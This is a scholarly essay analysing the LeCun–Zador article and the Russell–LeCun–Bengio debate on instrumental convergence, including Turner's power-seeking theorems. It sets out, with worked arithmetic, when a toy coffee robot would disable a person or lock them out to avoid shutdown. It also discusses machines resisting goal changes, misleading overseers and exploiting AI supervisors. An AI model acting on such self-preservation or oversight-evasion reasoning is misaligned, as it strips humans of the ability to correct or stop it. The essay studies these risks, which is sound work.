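The argument mostly succeeds against the view that intelligence itself produces a lust for power. Its best evidence comes from Asian elephants. According to LeCun and Zador, the females live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. The sexes presumably do not differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the difference in behaviour. LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone, and give orangutans as a second example.

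Two species are not enough to establish a correlation, and LeCun and Zador give no measurements. But a single clear exception is enough to refute the claim that high intelligence always brings a desire to dominate. Their remark that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest is weaker, because they offer no evidence for it and because differences in intelligence between people may be a poor guide to a machine far more intelligent than any person.

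The claim that machines will not have this drive is harder to defend than the claim that intelligence does not produce it. According to the subtitle in Scientific American, a survival instinct leads to the impulse to dominate, and AI has no such instinct because it "never needed to evolve". The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, objected in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that this does not follow. Even if evolution produces a survival instinct, other things might too, just as a burst water main can wet a street on a dry day.

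An editor may have written the subtitle, and the article can be read as making a more cautious argument. Our only examples of domineering intelligence come from evolution, and if evolution explains why they are domineering, they give us no reason to expect machines to be. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to seek dominance because apes do, but it doesn't answer Omohundro and Bostrom, who had a different reason for expecting machines to seek power.

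LeCun and Zador's examples from animals hint at why a machine might still seek power. Male elephants fight because the winners get to mate, and our ancestors' intelligence helped them reproduce by way of social dominance. In both cases natural selection favoured a drive for dominance because dominance was useful. A machine that plans ahead might work out that dominance is useful, which no elephant had to do, and it could then seek power without having any drive for it.

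LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence does not supply a final goal of dominating others, but an intelligent machine may still discover that dominating others would help it achieve some other goal. Their comparison of intelligence with horns makes this possibility easy to miss. A ram cannot use its horns to find out whether a fight is worth having, but it could use intelligence, which by LeCun and Zador's own definition is for applying knowledge in pursuit of a goal.

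The subtitle also concedes that a survival instinct "leads to" the impulse to dominate. An opponent who can find another source of self-preservation therefore has part of the argument that machines would seek to dominate. The opponent would still have to show that an instrumental reason to survive has the same effect as an instinct, which is far from obvious.

### How much of the original argument the article touches

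| Premise | LeCun and Zador's treatment of it |
|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently. | They state it and accept it. |
| 2. The system plans towards a final goal. | They do not dispute it, and they write of machines as serving goals. |
| 3. For most such goals, survival, resources and keeping the goal are useful means. | They leave it out. |
| 4. The goal omits something people need, and no safeguard makes up for the omission. | They leave it out, but imply that people will set suitable goals. |
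| 5. The system is capable enough for its interference with people to succeed. | They do not dispute it, and they imagine armies of superintelligent robots. |

LeCun and Zador's case rests on premise 1, that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal. This is nearly the same claim as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. LeCun and Zador find it reassuring because a machine that can have any goal need not want power, but Bostrom did not, because such a machine also need not care about people. Both inferences are correct, so premise 1 cannot settle the dispute.

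LeCun and Zador come closest to premise 3 when they discuss films in which a computer rules humanity in order to survive. Domination is a means in that story, but survival is the end, and the only source they consider for a wish to survive is an evolved instinct. They do not consider a machine that wants to survive so that it can finish a job. They write that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI, which is right about final goals, but according to premise 3, almost any goal would give an intelligent machine a reason to survive.

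LeCun and Zador address premise 4 in one sentence about Asimov. They write that he proposed his First Law of Robotics because he recognised that intelligence can serve any goal. Under the law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They do not quite say that engineers should adopt the law, but it is the only safeguard in the article. It is not reassuring, because Asimov built many of his plots around the unexpected results of such laws, and the law's second half is itself an open-ended goal. A robot that must not let anyone come to harm through inaction has a reason to resist being switched off, since somebody might get hurt while it is off.

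LeCun also doubted the law. In *Yann LeCun*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from the same period, he said he did not advocate Asimov's laws because he did not think they were practical. He preferred to hardwire some limits into machines, which would work roughly like the oath doctors swear. He also thought it was too early to ask how to design such objectives, because nobody yet knew how to build an autonomous intelligent machine. The article mentioned neither his doubts about the law nor his alternative.

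Turner, who found much of the subsequent debate confused, credited LeCun and Zador with at least one good point. People choose a machine's objective, so why must they choose one that gives it an incentive to seek power? This is a serious question, and results about randomly drawn goals do not answer it. But LeCun and Zador treat the answer as obvious. They do not mention that people might choose an objective badly, or that a harmless-looking objective might still give a machine reason to seek power.

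The phrase "whatever goals we set for it" has a further problem. In a warning now at the top of his review, TurnTrout calls it a misconception that reward functions specify a system's goals. In his view, a reward signal changes the system a little at a time during training, and the resulting machine need not want the reward. If he is right, engineers might set one goal and end up with a machine that pursues another. The warning also applies to any argument for AI risk that assumes a machine will pursue exactly the objective its makers wrote down.

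LeCun and Zador do not dispute premise 5, so their confidence that superintelligent robots would stay under human command depends entirely on what the robots would want. According to Mogg's *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, LeCun later gave the BBC's audience a different reassurance, saying that an advanced AI would run in a data centre with an off switch and that people would not build it if they realised it was unsafe. This does bear on premise 4. It would not satisfy Omohundro, whose chess robot has a reason to keep people away from the switch, but the public at least learns how LeCun expects humans to stay in control.

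### In defence of the omission

LeCun and Zador had fewer than a thousand words and were writing for people who knew about hostile computers mainly from films. They named no opponents, so they did not misattribute claims to any researcher. They also didn't name the study behind their figure for jobs, so leaving out Bostrom's name doesn't show that they were hiding him.

The press had been describing the danger in similar terms. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, a New York Times article (Metz, 2018), summarized Musk's fears as the idea that machines smarter than humans could turn against us, and referred readers to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001*. LeCun had heard Musk's worries at a dinner at Zuckerberg's house in November 2014. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter a few months earlier, so his own view may well have been less like these films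 than the summary suggested. But a reader of the summary could easily have formed the belief that LeCun and Zador set out to correct.

Bengio seems to have understood their purpose this way. In the Facebook discussion preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he defended research on misaligned objectives, but told LeCun that they were both trying to separate this research from the "terminator scenarios which some people in the media are brandishing". Telling the public that these scenarios rest on a mistake is worthwhile, even if a better argument for concern exists.

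One can also defend the omission by arguing that premise 3 is false of real machines. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the word "goal" covers both the non-negotiable drives of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self and a deep impulse towards self-preservation, and the programmed goals of digital systems, which are narrow, context-dependent targets that involve no self. If he is right, a machine could have a programmed goal without acquiring any interest in its own survival, and LeCun and Zador left out nothing that mattered.

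One weakness of this defence of the article is that readers who have never heard that a machine might protect itself for the sake of its task cannot judge whether Boudry has refuted the idea. A later piece for general readers, Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, does name instrumental convergence, so its readers at least learn that the argument exists. It rejects the argument for likening AI too closely to evolved organisms. That objection is doubtful, because Omohundro derived his robot's behaviour from its goal of playing chess, not from any likeness to animals.

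### What LeCun had already heard

The strongest criticism of the omission is that other researchers had already put the missing argument to LeCun more than once. On 11 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute publicised a letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). When AI Magazine printed the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it listed the earliest signatories in the order they signed, with LeCun eleventh.

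The letter referred readers to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a longer document with the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), which AI Magazine printed in the same issue. They wrote that if a system selects the actions that best allow it to complete a task, then avoiding conditions that would stop it from pursuing the task is "a natural subgoal". Such a system would rationally avoid being deactivated or given a different purpose. They added that people had made the same argument about acquiring resources, and cited Omohundro and Bostrom for both points. This is premise 3, and LeCun had publicly endorsed the document as a guide to research.

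He may have signed the letter without reading the attachment, as people often do. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine went to press. The one-page letter discusses benefits and pitfalls in general and does not mention machines that resist being switched off.

In February 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook, in a post he labelled as not really serious, that a machine would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable" to take over the world. Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, responded in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). He wrote that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent AI, and that the worry in *Superintelligence* and elsewhere was about "convergent instrumental goals that are incidentally harmful to human society".

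Muehlhauser also quoted Russell's more mathematical statement of premise 4. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about some of those variables. For example, a machine that plans a firm's deliveries might have an objective that counts only fuel and arrival times. If parcels arrive sooner when drivers take shorter breaks, the machine will eliminate the breaks, even though nobody programmed it to be hostile to drivers.

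LeCun may not have seen a post on a personal blog. But he and Bostrom both attended a private AI conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, where, as Metz reports, a nine-person panel discussed superintelligence. Two months later, Russell criticized LeCun in Vanity Fair, and LeCun brought up that criticism in the discussion under his own article.

The most telling evidence is LeCun's answer when the host of the Lex Fridman Podcast asked him whether HAL was flawed or evil. He said neither, and called the film an example of "value misalignment". He said that if someone gives a machine an objective without constraints such as not killing people, the machine will do damaging things to achieve it if it has the power. He compared this to human societies, which use laws and education to stop people from doing the bad things they would otherwise do.

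That is a fair short statement of much of the original argument, including the faulty goal, the missing safeguard and the capable machine. It took him a few sentences, and he used the same film that the article presents as a story about self-preservation. Metz also explained a badly chosen objective to newspaper readers in two sentences, using the example of an OpenAI system that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. Lack of space is therefore a poor excuse, since LeCun and Zador could have made room by cutting one or two of their elephant examples.

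Under the fourth step of the procedure, this means that LeCun was not ignorant, but it does not make the article more complete. None of it counts against Zador, because neither Muehlhauser nor Russell had addressed him.

### The verdict on the article

The passages about horns and elephants are accurate as a reply to people who think that intelligence brings a craving for power. The verdict on the article as a whole is "weak target". LeCun and Zador did not misstate Bostrom's or Russell's position, because they did not report it. But their conclusion goes beyond the films. They wrote that we "dramatically overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover", and an accidental takeover is what Bostrom and Russell were worried about. LeCun and Zador argue against a different case, in which a robot deliberately seizes power of its own volition.

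LeCun and Zador's article would have been accurate if its conclusion had been narrower. They could also have kept the broad conclusion, but acknowledged that some researchers expect machines to seek power as a means to harmless-looking goals, and argued that engineers will build in enough safeguards to prevent it. The verdict would then have been "premise rejected", and readers would have known what the disagreement was about.

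## Russell's coffee robot and what it proves

LeCun and Zador's article left out the idea that a machine might protect itself to finish a job. Russell raised it in the discussion under LeCun's Facebook post, saying it was trivial to construct a toy Markov decision process (MDP) in which a robot disables a person so that it can fetch coffee. An MDP models an agent that chooses actions step by step, with set probabilities for each action's results and set rewards for those results. A toy MDP has so few states that a person can find the best actions with a calculator.

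The agent in Russell's example gets its only reward from fetching the coffee. There is also what he calls a "human", who might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that can switch off that human. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records his conclusion that the agent "will necessarily press that button", however small the chance that the human would switch it off. He stressed that the agent has no hatred, no desire for power and no built-in survival instinct. He added that nobody could address this point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

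### The arithmetic

Russell gave no numbers, so suppose, for illustration, that the robot needs ten steps to deliver the coffee and gets a reward of 1 on delivery. It discounts the future by 1 per cent a step, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99 one step away and 0.99² two steps away. At each step, the person switches the robot off with probability p, in which case it gets no reward. Pressing the button takes one extra step, and nobody can switch the robot off during that step or afterwards.

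A robot that doesn't press the button has to get through all ten steps, so its expected reward is (0.99(1 − p))¹⁰, or 0.818 if p is 1 per cent. A robot that presses the button first is certain to deliver the coffee, but one step later, so its expected reward is 0.99¹¹, or 0.895. Pressing the button is therefore the optimal solution, which in an MDP means only that it has the highest expected reward. The robot loses about 0.009 in reward by arriving a step later but avoids a nearly 10 per cent chance of never arriving.

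Russell's "however small" is not quite right for this robot. Pressing is better only if (1 − p)¹⁰ is less than 0.99, which requires p to be above about 0.1 per cent. It would be better at every p above zero only if pressing took no extra time or the robot did not mind waiting. Russell didn't mention a penalty for pressing, so he may have assumed there was none. But he had made a similar claim in Vanity Fair without any MDP to limit it, saying that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". That is too strong, because some risks are too small to be worth countering.

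This correction is not very reassuring, because a tenth of a per cent is a low threshold and it gets lower as the task gets longer. If delivery takes 100 steps instead of ten, the robot does better by pressing whenever p is above about 0.01 per cent. Other changes to the model matter more.

| Version of the task | Value of leaving the person alone | Value of pressing the button | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
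| Switch-off chance of 1% a step | 0.818 | 0.895 | Press |
| Switch-off chance of 0.05% a step | 0.900 | 0.895 | Leave alone |
| Same, but pressing takes no time | 0.900 | 0.904 | Press |
| Chance of 1%, with a penalty of 0.1 for harm | 0.818 | 0.795 | Leave alone |
| Chance of 1%, with a 10% chance that pressing fails and ends the task | 0.818 | 0.806 | Leave alone |

At a switch-off chance of 1 per cent, pressing the button is worth 0.077 more than leaving it alone. If the designers add an immediate penalty for harming the person, any penalty above 0.077, less than a tenth of the coffee's value, makes leaving the button alone the better choice. A penalty of 1 would be enough at any switch-off chance, since even a robot facing certain shutdown gains only 0.895 by pressing. LeCun replied to Russell that engineers would put safeguard terms in the objective, which amounts to adding such a penalty.

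The penalty deters only the actions it covers. If the robot can also spend one step locking the person out of the kitchen, away from the switch, it gets 0.895 with no penalty, so it will lock the door. The penalty also has to grow with the reward. If a delivery is worth 100 instead of 1, the robot will still take the penalized action when the penalty is below about 7.7.

The choice also reverses if pressing the button is risky enough. The attempt might fail and end the task, perhaps because the person notices and pulls the plug. If the chance of that is above about 8.6 per cent, the robot does better to leave the person alone.

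### What the example shows about dominance

Russell's example refutes the claim that a machine would need a dominance drive to have a reason to disable someone. One counterexample is enough, as it was with LeCun and Zador's elephants. Nothing in the coffee robot's reward refers to people, power or survival. If the person could not switch the robot off, it would have no reason to disable them.

Russell builds three of the original argument's five premises into the MDP: the robot plans towards a goal (premise 2), the goal leaves out the person and no safeguard makes up for it (premise 4), and the button works (premise 5). From these he derives an instance of premise 3, that survival is a useful means. Because the three premises are assumed, the example doesn't show that real robots will be like this one. Russell is right that nobody can argue with the mathematics, but someone can accept all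 of it and still think that no competent engineer would build the robot.

### Zador's objection

Zador asked who says that switching off the human is the optimal solution. In Russell's MDP, anyone can check that it is, as long as pressing the button carries a small enough penalty and works reliably enough. But Zador then described a different situation. He wrote that a robot that was not omnipotent would be taking a considerable risk, because humans would retaliate or might build well-armed "protector robots" solely to stop other robots from killing people. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy.

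Russell's example contains one person, and the button "switches off that human". Within a few sentences, Zador went from that person to "destroying humanity" and "the genocide strategy", though Russell had said nothing about killing all humans. This part of Zador's comment misstates the example, and the change affects the argument because a robot that attacks everybody runs a much greater risk of retaliation than one that disables the only other person in the room.

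In Zador's defence, his article with LeCun was about an AI takeover, and a robot that harms one person over a cup of coffee is closer to an industrial accident. Anyone who argues from Russell's example to a catastrophe has to explain why a machine would act against people in general and how it could succeed, because the MDP doesn't cover either.

Zador's point about retaliation is also good when applied to the single person. In the model, retaliation is the chance that pressing fails and ends the task, and a chance of 8.6 per cent is enough to deter the robot. The robot then behaves well only because people can stop it, so a more capable robot might not be deterred.

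The forcefield supports Russell's argument more than Zador's. If putting it up takes one step, it is worth 0.895, the same as pressing the button, so Zador is right that disabling the person is no longer the only optimal solution. But every optimal solution in this version of the model prevents people from switching the robot off. The robot still has no drive to dominate anybody. Russell replied that a robot nobody could ever switch off was "one of the things we are trying to avoid".

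The rest of Russell's reply was sarcastic. He thanked Zador for clearing up that 2+2 is not 4, because the answer would be different if the 2 were a 3. He had claimed only that switching off the human is optimal in the MDP as he defined it. He called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took this to mean that armed defensive robots could make things worse, since their values might be misaligned too.

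Zador answered that a better analogy was finding X and Y such that X + Y = 4. The killer coffee robot is like X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a solution, but not a "particularly natural or likely or good" one. He thought people focus on this solution because killing is one of the main solutions humans default to, although it is not especially common in nature.

Russell's analogy fits his own example. An MDP with fixed rewards and probabilities has a definite best value, whereas X + Y = 4 has infinitely many solutions and no standard for choosing among them. The robot's standard is its expected reward, whether or not people would find the resulting behaviour natural. But Zador's answer includes the word "likely", and even if the killer robot is the right answer to Russell's problem, the example leaves open how often real machines will face a problem like that.

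### Two kinds of coffee robot

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a forum post from the following month, defends LeCun by arguing that Russell's example makes readers think of two machines at once. One is a "Javan Roomba", a cup holder on wheels that comes when someone calls for coffee. Its programmers have already decided nearly everything about the errand, and the button in the MDP is just another output. This machine may cause a minor burn, but it is not going to take over the world.

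The other is a "Promethean Servant", which can carry out requests it was never trained for, whether fetching coffee or finding a cure for Alzheimer's. It must work out whose coffee to fetch, that the route should not go through Timbuktu, and that downloading a photograph of a cup will not do. *Fetch The Coffee!* asks why a machine that gets all this right would wrongly count a fatal coffee delivery as a success. If the same general understanding answers both kinds of question, designers might get some safeguards without having to build them separately. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes a related difficulty called the wise fool problem, in which the machine is wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to appreciate the reasons against it.

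This is a serious reason to doubt that the toy MDP resembles a capable robot. LeCun could have used it, but he relied on the engineers' good sense instead.

One commenter replied by describing a robot that people train by rating its deliveries. It learns to dislike spills because its raters marked them down. But its training never included a situation in which killing someone would get the coffee there faster, so it learns nothing against killing. This robot could answer most of the questions about coffee correctly and still be dangerous if it later became far more capable. Russell's arithmetic and the commenter's story can't show whether a machine with that much understanding would really have such a gap in its motives, which is an empirical question.

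Another commenter defended Russell but conceded that his argument assumes that the agent's model of its situation includes the relevant facts, and thought people should state that assumption. This seems right, because a robot whose model includes the kitchen and the cup but no off switch has no reason to guard the switch, however well it plans.

### Turner's random goals

In his review of the Facebook discussion, Turner wrote that the participants should have taken a fixed environment and their beliefs about what objective a machine might have, and debated the probability that seeking power is optimal. He thought none of them had identified this as the question to argue about. Once the environment and beliefs are fixed, the question is mathematical, and one can sometimes prove the answer. Turner, then at Oregon State University, had been working on a proof since the summer but had not finished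 it when the discussion took place in September.

Turner published his first results that December in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Russell had chosen one goal and worked out the best action for it. Turner fixed the environment and drew the goal at random, much as Gallow later did with Sia. He drew each state's reward independently from the same distribution, then asked which actions are optimal for the largest share of goals.

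He defined power as the ability to achieve goals in general, and measured it with this formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (V(s, γ) − E)

Here γ is the discount factor, which was 0.99 for the coffee robot. V(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s, averaged over the random goals, and E is the average reward of a single state. Subtracting E removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with no choices has a power of 1/2, and one that can pick any of three states and stay there has a power of 3/4, because the best of three random rewards averages 3/4.

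*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's post explaining the theorems to other researchers, gives a simple example. An agent can eat candy now or wait, and if it waits, it can then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. The outcome is permanent. If the agent cares about almost nothing beyond the next step, candy and waiting are equally likely to be optimal. If it cares a great deal about the distant future, waiting is optimal for two thirds of goals, because two of the three final outcomes are available only by waiting.

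Shutdown can be one of these final outcomes. If there are 100 of them and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, then being off is the best outcome for only one goal in 100. A sufficiently farsighted agent with any of the other goals has reason to avoid shutdown, provided the other outcomes are within its reach. This supports Russell's point that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, and extends it beyond his example to many goals. It also partly answers Zador, since avoiding shutdown is in this sense a likely solution rather than an oddity like X = 642.

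Turner's introduction cited the Facebook discussion as evidence of the disagreement. He claimed that the sceptics' positions were "contradicted by reasonable interpretations of our theorems". That claim was too strong as a reply to LeCun and Zador, because they expected people to choose the machine's goals rather than draw them at random.

### How Turner qualified his results

Turner soon had to correct his own reading of the theorems as well. Two other researchers pointed out that an agent will not always choose the option that gives it the most power. For example, a school leaver might choose between college, which leads to two careers, and trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more power because it leaves all three careers open. But if every career is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is better two thirds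 of the time. A later version of Turner's paper includes an environment with the same structure, in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of goals.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the version published at a leading machine learning conference, no longer needed independent random rewards. Turner and his colleagues took any set of rewards and considered every way of reshuffling them among the states. Suppose there are three final outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments. In the other four, a farsighted agent that can reach all three outcomes avoids shutdown.

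In these theorems, something holds for "most" reward functions if at least as many reshufflings favour it as oppose it. This is weaker than it sounds, since a bare majority would be enough. The theorems also require certain symmetries in the environment. Roughly, the larger set of options has to contain a copy of the smaller one. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other final outcomes. So an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will tend to avoid the ghosts, even though most of the reshuffled goals have nothing to do with the game's score.

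Turner and colleagues were much more careful about what follows from this, and stated outright that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. Their results are about optimal behaviour in environments that the agent can observe completely, but in many real tasks some relevant information is hidden, and the behaviour that machines learn is rarely optimal. They also wrote that they did not yet formally understand when agents that seek power would disempower others.

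They also acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is one of Thorstad's main objections. The theorems show that anyone can turn a desirable reward function into many undesirable ones by reshuffling it, but we want to know what happens when designers use their judgement. The theorems may still be relevant if good rewards are very hard to specify, but that claim needs a separate argument.

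*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. It requires only that the agent be retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If a small change of goal could send the agent to any of a hundred outcomes, most such changes will send it somewhere other than shutdown, even if it plans imperfectly.

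In May 2023, Turner added a warning to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He now considered the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". As in the warning on his review, his reason was that a reward function does not specify a machine's goal. He thought the 2022 paper treated rewards more realistically.

The same doubt applies to Russell's coffee robot. Engineers could reward a robot for every delivery during training and produce one that carries cups very well but never compares the value of pressing a button with the value of leaving it alone. Russell's calculation applies to a robot that does compare the two, either because its engineers built it to plan or because it learned to during training.

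## Whether LeCun misunderstood Russell or rejected his premises

Russell had used the coffee robot against LeCun once before. In the Vanity Fair article *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*, Dowd (2017) reported that LeCun had told the BBC there would be no Terminator scenario, because people would not build robots with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. She then quoted Russell complaining that LeCun kept denying that machines would have "any self-preservation instinct". Russell called LeCun's denial mathematically false and said people had explained the matter to him "in very simple terms".

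Whether the charge is fair depends on what "instinct" means. If an instinct is a built-in drive, LeCun was right, and Russell's coffee robot has no such instinct, but if the word covers any reason to stay in operation, LeCun's claim is false of that robot. LeCun's comments to the BBC, at least in Dowd's paraphrase, were about what people would build into robots. He apparently said nothing about reasons a robot might acquire from its task, so Russell had some grounds for thinking that LeCun had missed the point.

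LeCun pasted the passage into the 2019 Facebook thread, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and introduced it as the place where "Stuart calls me stupid". Russell hadn't used that word, though his phrase "very simple terms" comes close. LeCun answered the charge by writing, "It's not that I don't understand it."

### LeCun's own version of the argument

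When Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of Russell's example, LeCun began by restating the argument. He wrote that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead, so it will come to protect itself as an "instrumental sub-goal" and may even kill someone who gets in its way.

This covers most of the five premises and doesn't add a dominance drive. LeCun states premise 3, at least for survival, and the words "instrumental sub-goal" show he knew the robot was supposed to protect itself so that it could fetch the coffee. He implies premise 2, since only a system that plans could develop a sub-goal, and premise 5, since the robot has to be capable of killing whoever gets in its way. He doesn't mention premise 1, but he had just published an article with Zador that was based on it.

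LeCun addresses premise 4 at the end of the same comment, where he says the argument would matter only if people gave superintelligent machines moronic objectives and no safeguards. He denies that engineers would be foolish enough to do this. The comment therefore counts as "premise rejected" and shows that LeCun understood the argument in 2019, whether or not he had in 2017.

His version still has two flaws. "Moronic" suggests that the argument needs foolish engineers, whereas Russell expects sensible ones to get the objective wrong because nobody can write down everything people want. LeCun also leaves out part of premise 3, the machine's reason to keep its goal unchanged, which matters for one of the five replies he went on to give.

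### A task that ends

LeCun's first reply was that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, and you can then turn it off. This limits premise 3 to the period before the machine achieves its goal. He is right about Russell's MDP, where the only reward comes with the coffee, so the robot loses nothing if someone switches it off after the delivery. But the robot presses its button before the delivery, when it still has the reward to lose.

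Many goals have no such end. Olds's stock market machine can always make more money, and software that maximises clicks can always get another click. Even a household robot would probably have a standing order to bring coffee whenever someone asked, so staying switched on would remain useful as long as anyone in the house drank coffee.

Nobody in the thread responded directly to this reply. LeCun could have developed it by recommending that engineers give powerful machines only short tasks with a definite end. That would be a real safeguard, but the engineers would have to define the end carefully, as shown by Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips.

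### Safeguards in the objective

LeCun's second reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent and very powerful machine an open-ended objective without "some safeguard terms". This denies premise 4. He later compared the danger to that of building cars without brakes, which would kill people, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes.

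Rossi asked a similar question more politely, wondering why we would build machines that are not aligned with our values. She thought value alignment was difficult, but expected combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning to bring it closer. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many caveats to include them all in an objective function, and that people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

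Russell answered Rossi that we build misaligned machines "all the time". Besides clickthroughs, he mentioned photo-labelling software and named Jacky Alciné, a programmer who found in 2015 that Google's software had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both black, as gorillas. Software that minimises its total number of errors treats this as no worse than mistaking a spaniel for a terrier. No one at Google wanted that result, and presumably no one there was unbelievably stupid. Russell concluded that there was no hope of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine.

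LeCun objected that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends. Russell said this supported his point, because Facebook had changed the objective only after finding it was the wrong one. He conceded that the platform was not very smart, but thought it was very powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day.

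On the second reply, Russell has the stronger argument. LeCun had said that only stupid people would put a bad objective into a powerful machine, but his own employer, Facebook, had done so. LeCun could say that he meant a machine that was also superintelligent, and that engineers would be more careful with one. This is possible, but the Facebook case is still evidence that able engineers can choose a harmful objective without realising it.

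Bengio added that LeCun's confidence in engineers has to extend to all of them. Even if there are ways to make AI safe, he asked, how can we guarantee that no one will act stupidly, or more likely greedily, and release a dangerous system? LeCun's question about the brakes is reasonable to ask of a reputable car company, but it is less reassuring when applied to everyone who might one day be able to build a car.

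### Changing the objective later

LeCun's third reply was that only incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add new terms to the objective when a machine misbehaved in a way they hadn't foreseen. This also denies premise 4, but it requires less of engineers than the second reply, because it allows them to make mistakes as long as they can correct them.

LeCun thought people had long experience of this, since we teach children how to behave and use laws to give adults, companies and governments reasons not to steal or kill. He argued that machines should be easier to control, because we can only influence what a person wants from the outside, but we can rewrite a machine's objective directly. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave well without programming every lesson. He said he had proposed this in earlier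 talks, and *A Path to AI*, his slides for a January 2017 talk, does describe an agent whose objective is partly "hardwired and immutable" and partly trainable (LeCun, 2017).

The Facebook case supports LeCun here. The company chose a bad objective, noticed the side effects and changed it, which he called unremarkable. Russell replied that the platform was presumably still optimising some fixed objective, and that nobody could switch it off because it belonged to a corporation designed to maximise profit. But that resistance would come from the corporation, since Facebook's software did nothing to stop anybody from changing its objective.

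LeCun's omission matters because a more capable machine might try to stop people from changing its goal. Bostrom and Omohundro argue that a machine that plans towards a goal has reason to do so. Even if its designers had built a good mechanism for amending the objective, the machine would have reason to disable it, hide its bad behaviour or mislead the people in charge of the amendments. Southan and his co-authors dispute that rationality gives every agent such a reason. LeCun could have made a similar objection, but he wrote as if a machine's objective would stay as easy to edit as any other software.

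Bengio came closest to raising this. He agreed that we have much more control over machines than over people, but thought it hard to deny that some future system might "foil our attempts" to set its objective. LeCun suggested building a second, equally powerful AI to set the first one's objective, and compared this second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, two neural networks are trained against each other. One produces, for example, artificial photographs of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, which forces the first to improve.

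Bengio, one of the inventors of the GAN, replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If you hold the discriminator fixed and train the other network to satisfy it, that network converges on a single kind of output, such as one face that happens to score well. By analogy, a machine that was good at satisfying its AI supervisor might do so by exploiting the supervisor's errors instead of behaving well. Bengio concluded that much more research was needed, and said he wasn't afraid of research challenges.

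### Fossil-fuel companies

LeCun concluded that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with the example of climate change, which nobody designed and which many people consider an existential or nearly existential threat. People created corporations to maximise profit, and according to Russell the fossil-fuel companies began planning for global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that outwitted the rest of the human race. The companies lost the academic argument, he wrote, but "won in the real world".

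If climate change really is that dangerous, it refutes LeCun's claim as worded. The example is weaker as an analogy for instrumental convergence, because companies are made up of people, and some executives may enjoy power for its own sake. LeCun also reasonably answered that Russell was describing a problem of law, economics and the control of complex systems, not of AI in particular. He said that we correct the objectives of companies and governments, but admitted that this occasionally fails with governments, and called that a more immediate existential threat than AI.

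Russell could accept nearly all of that. He compared a faulty objective to what economists call an externality, a harm that does not appear in the accounts of whoever causes it. A government can measure pollution and tax it, but when software changes what its users want or believe, it is very hard to measure the damage and charge anyone for it. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about their objective and therefore leave alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear. Bengio liked this idea.

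### Stopping the machine by force

LeCun's fourth and fifth replies were about what to do if the first three failed. In the fourth, he denied premise 5, arguing that the laws of physics limit even the most intelligent machine and that its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack. He pointed out that a virus can kill you even though it is far less intelligent than you are.

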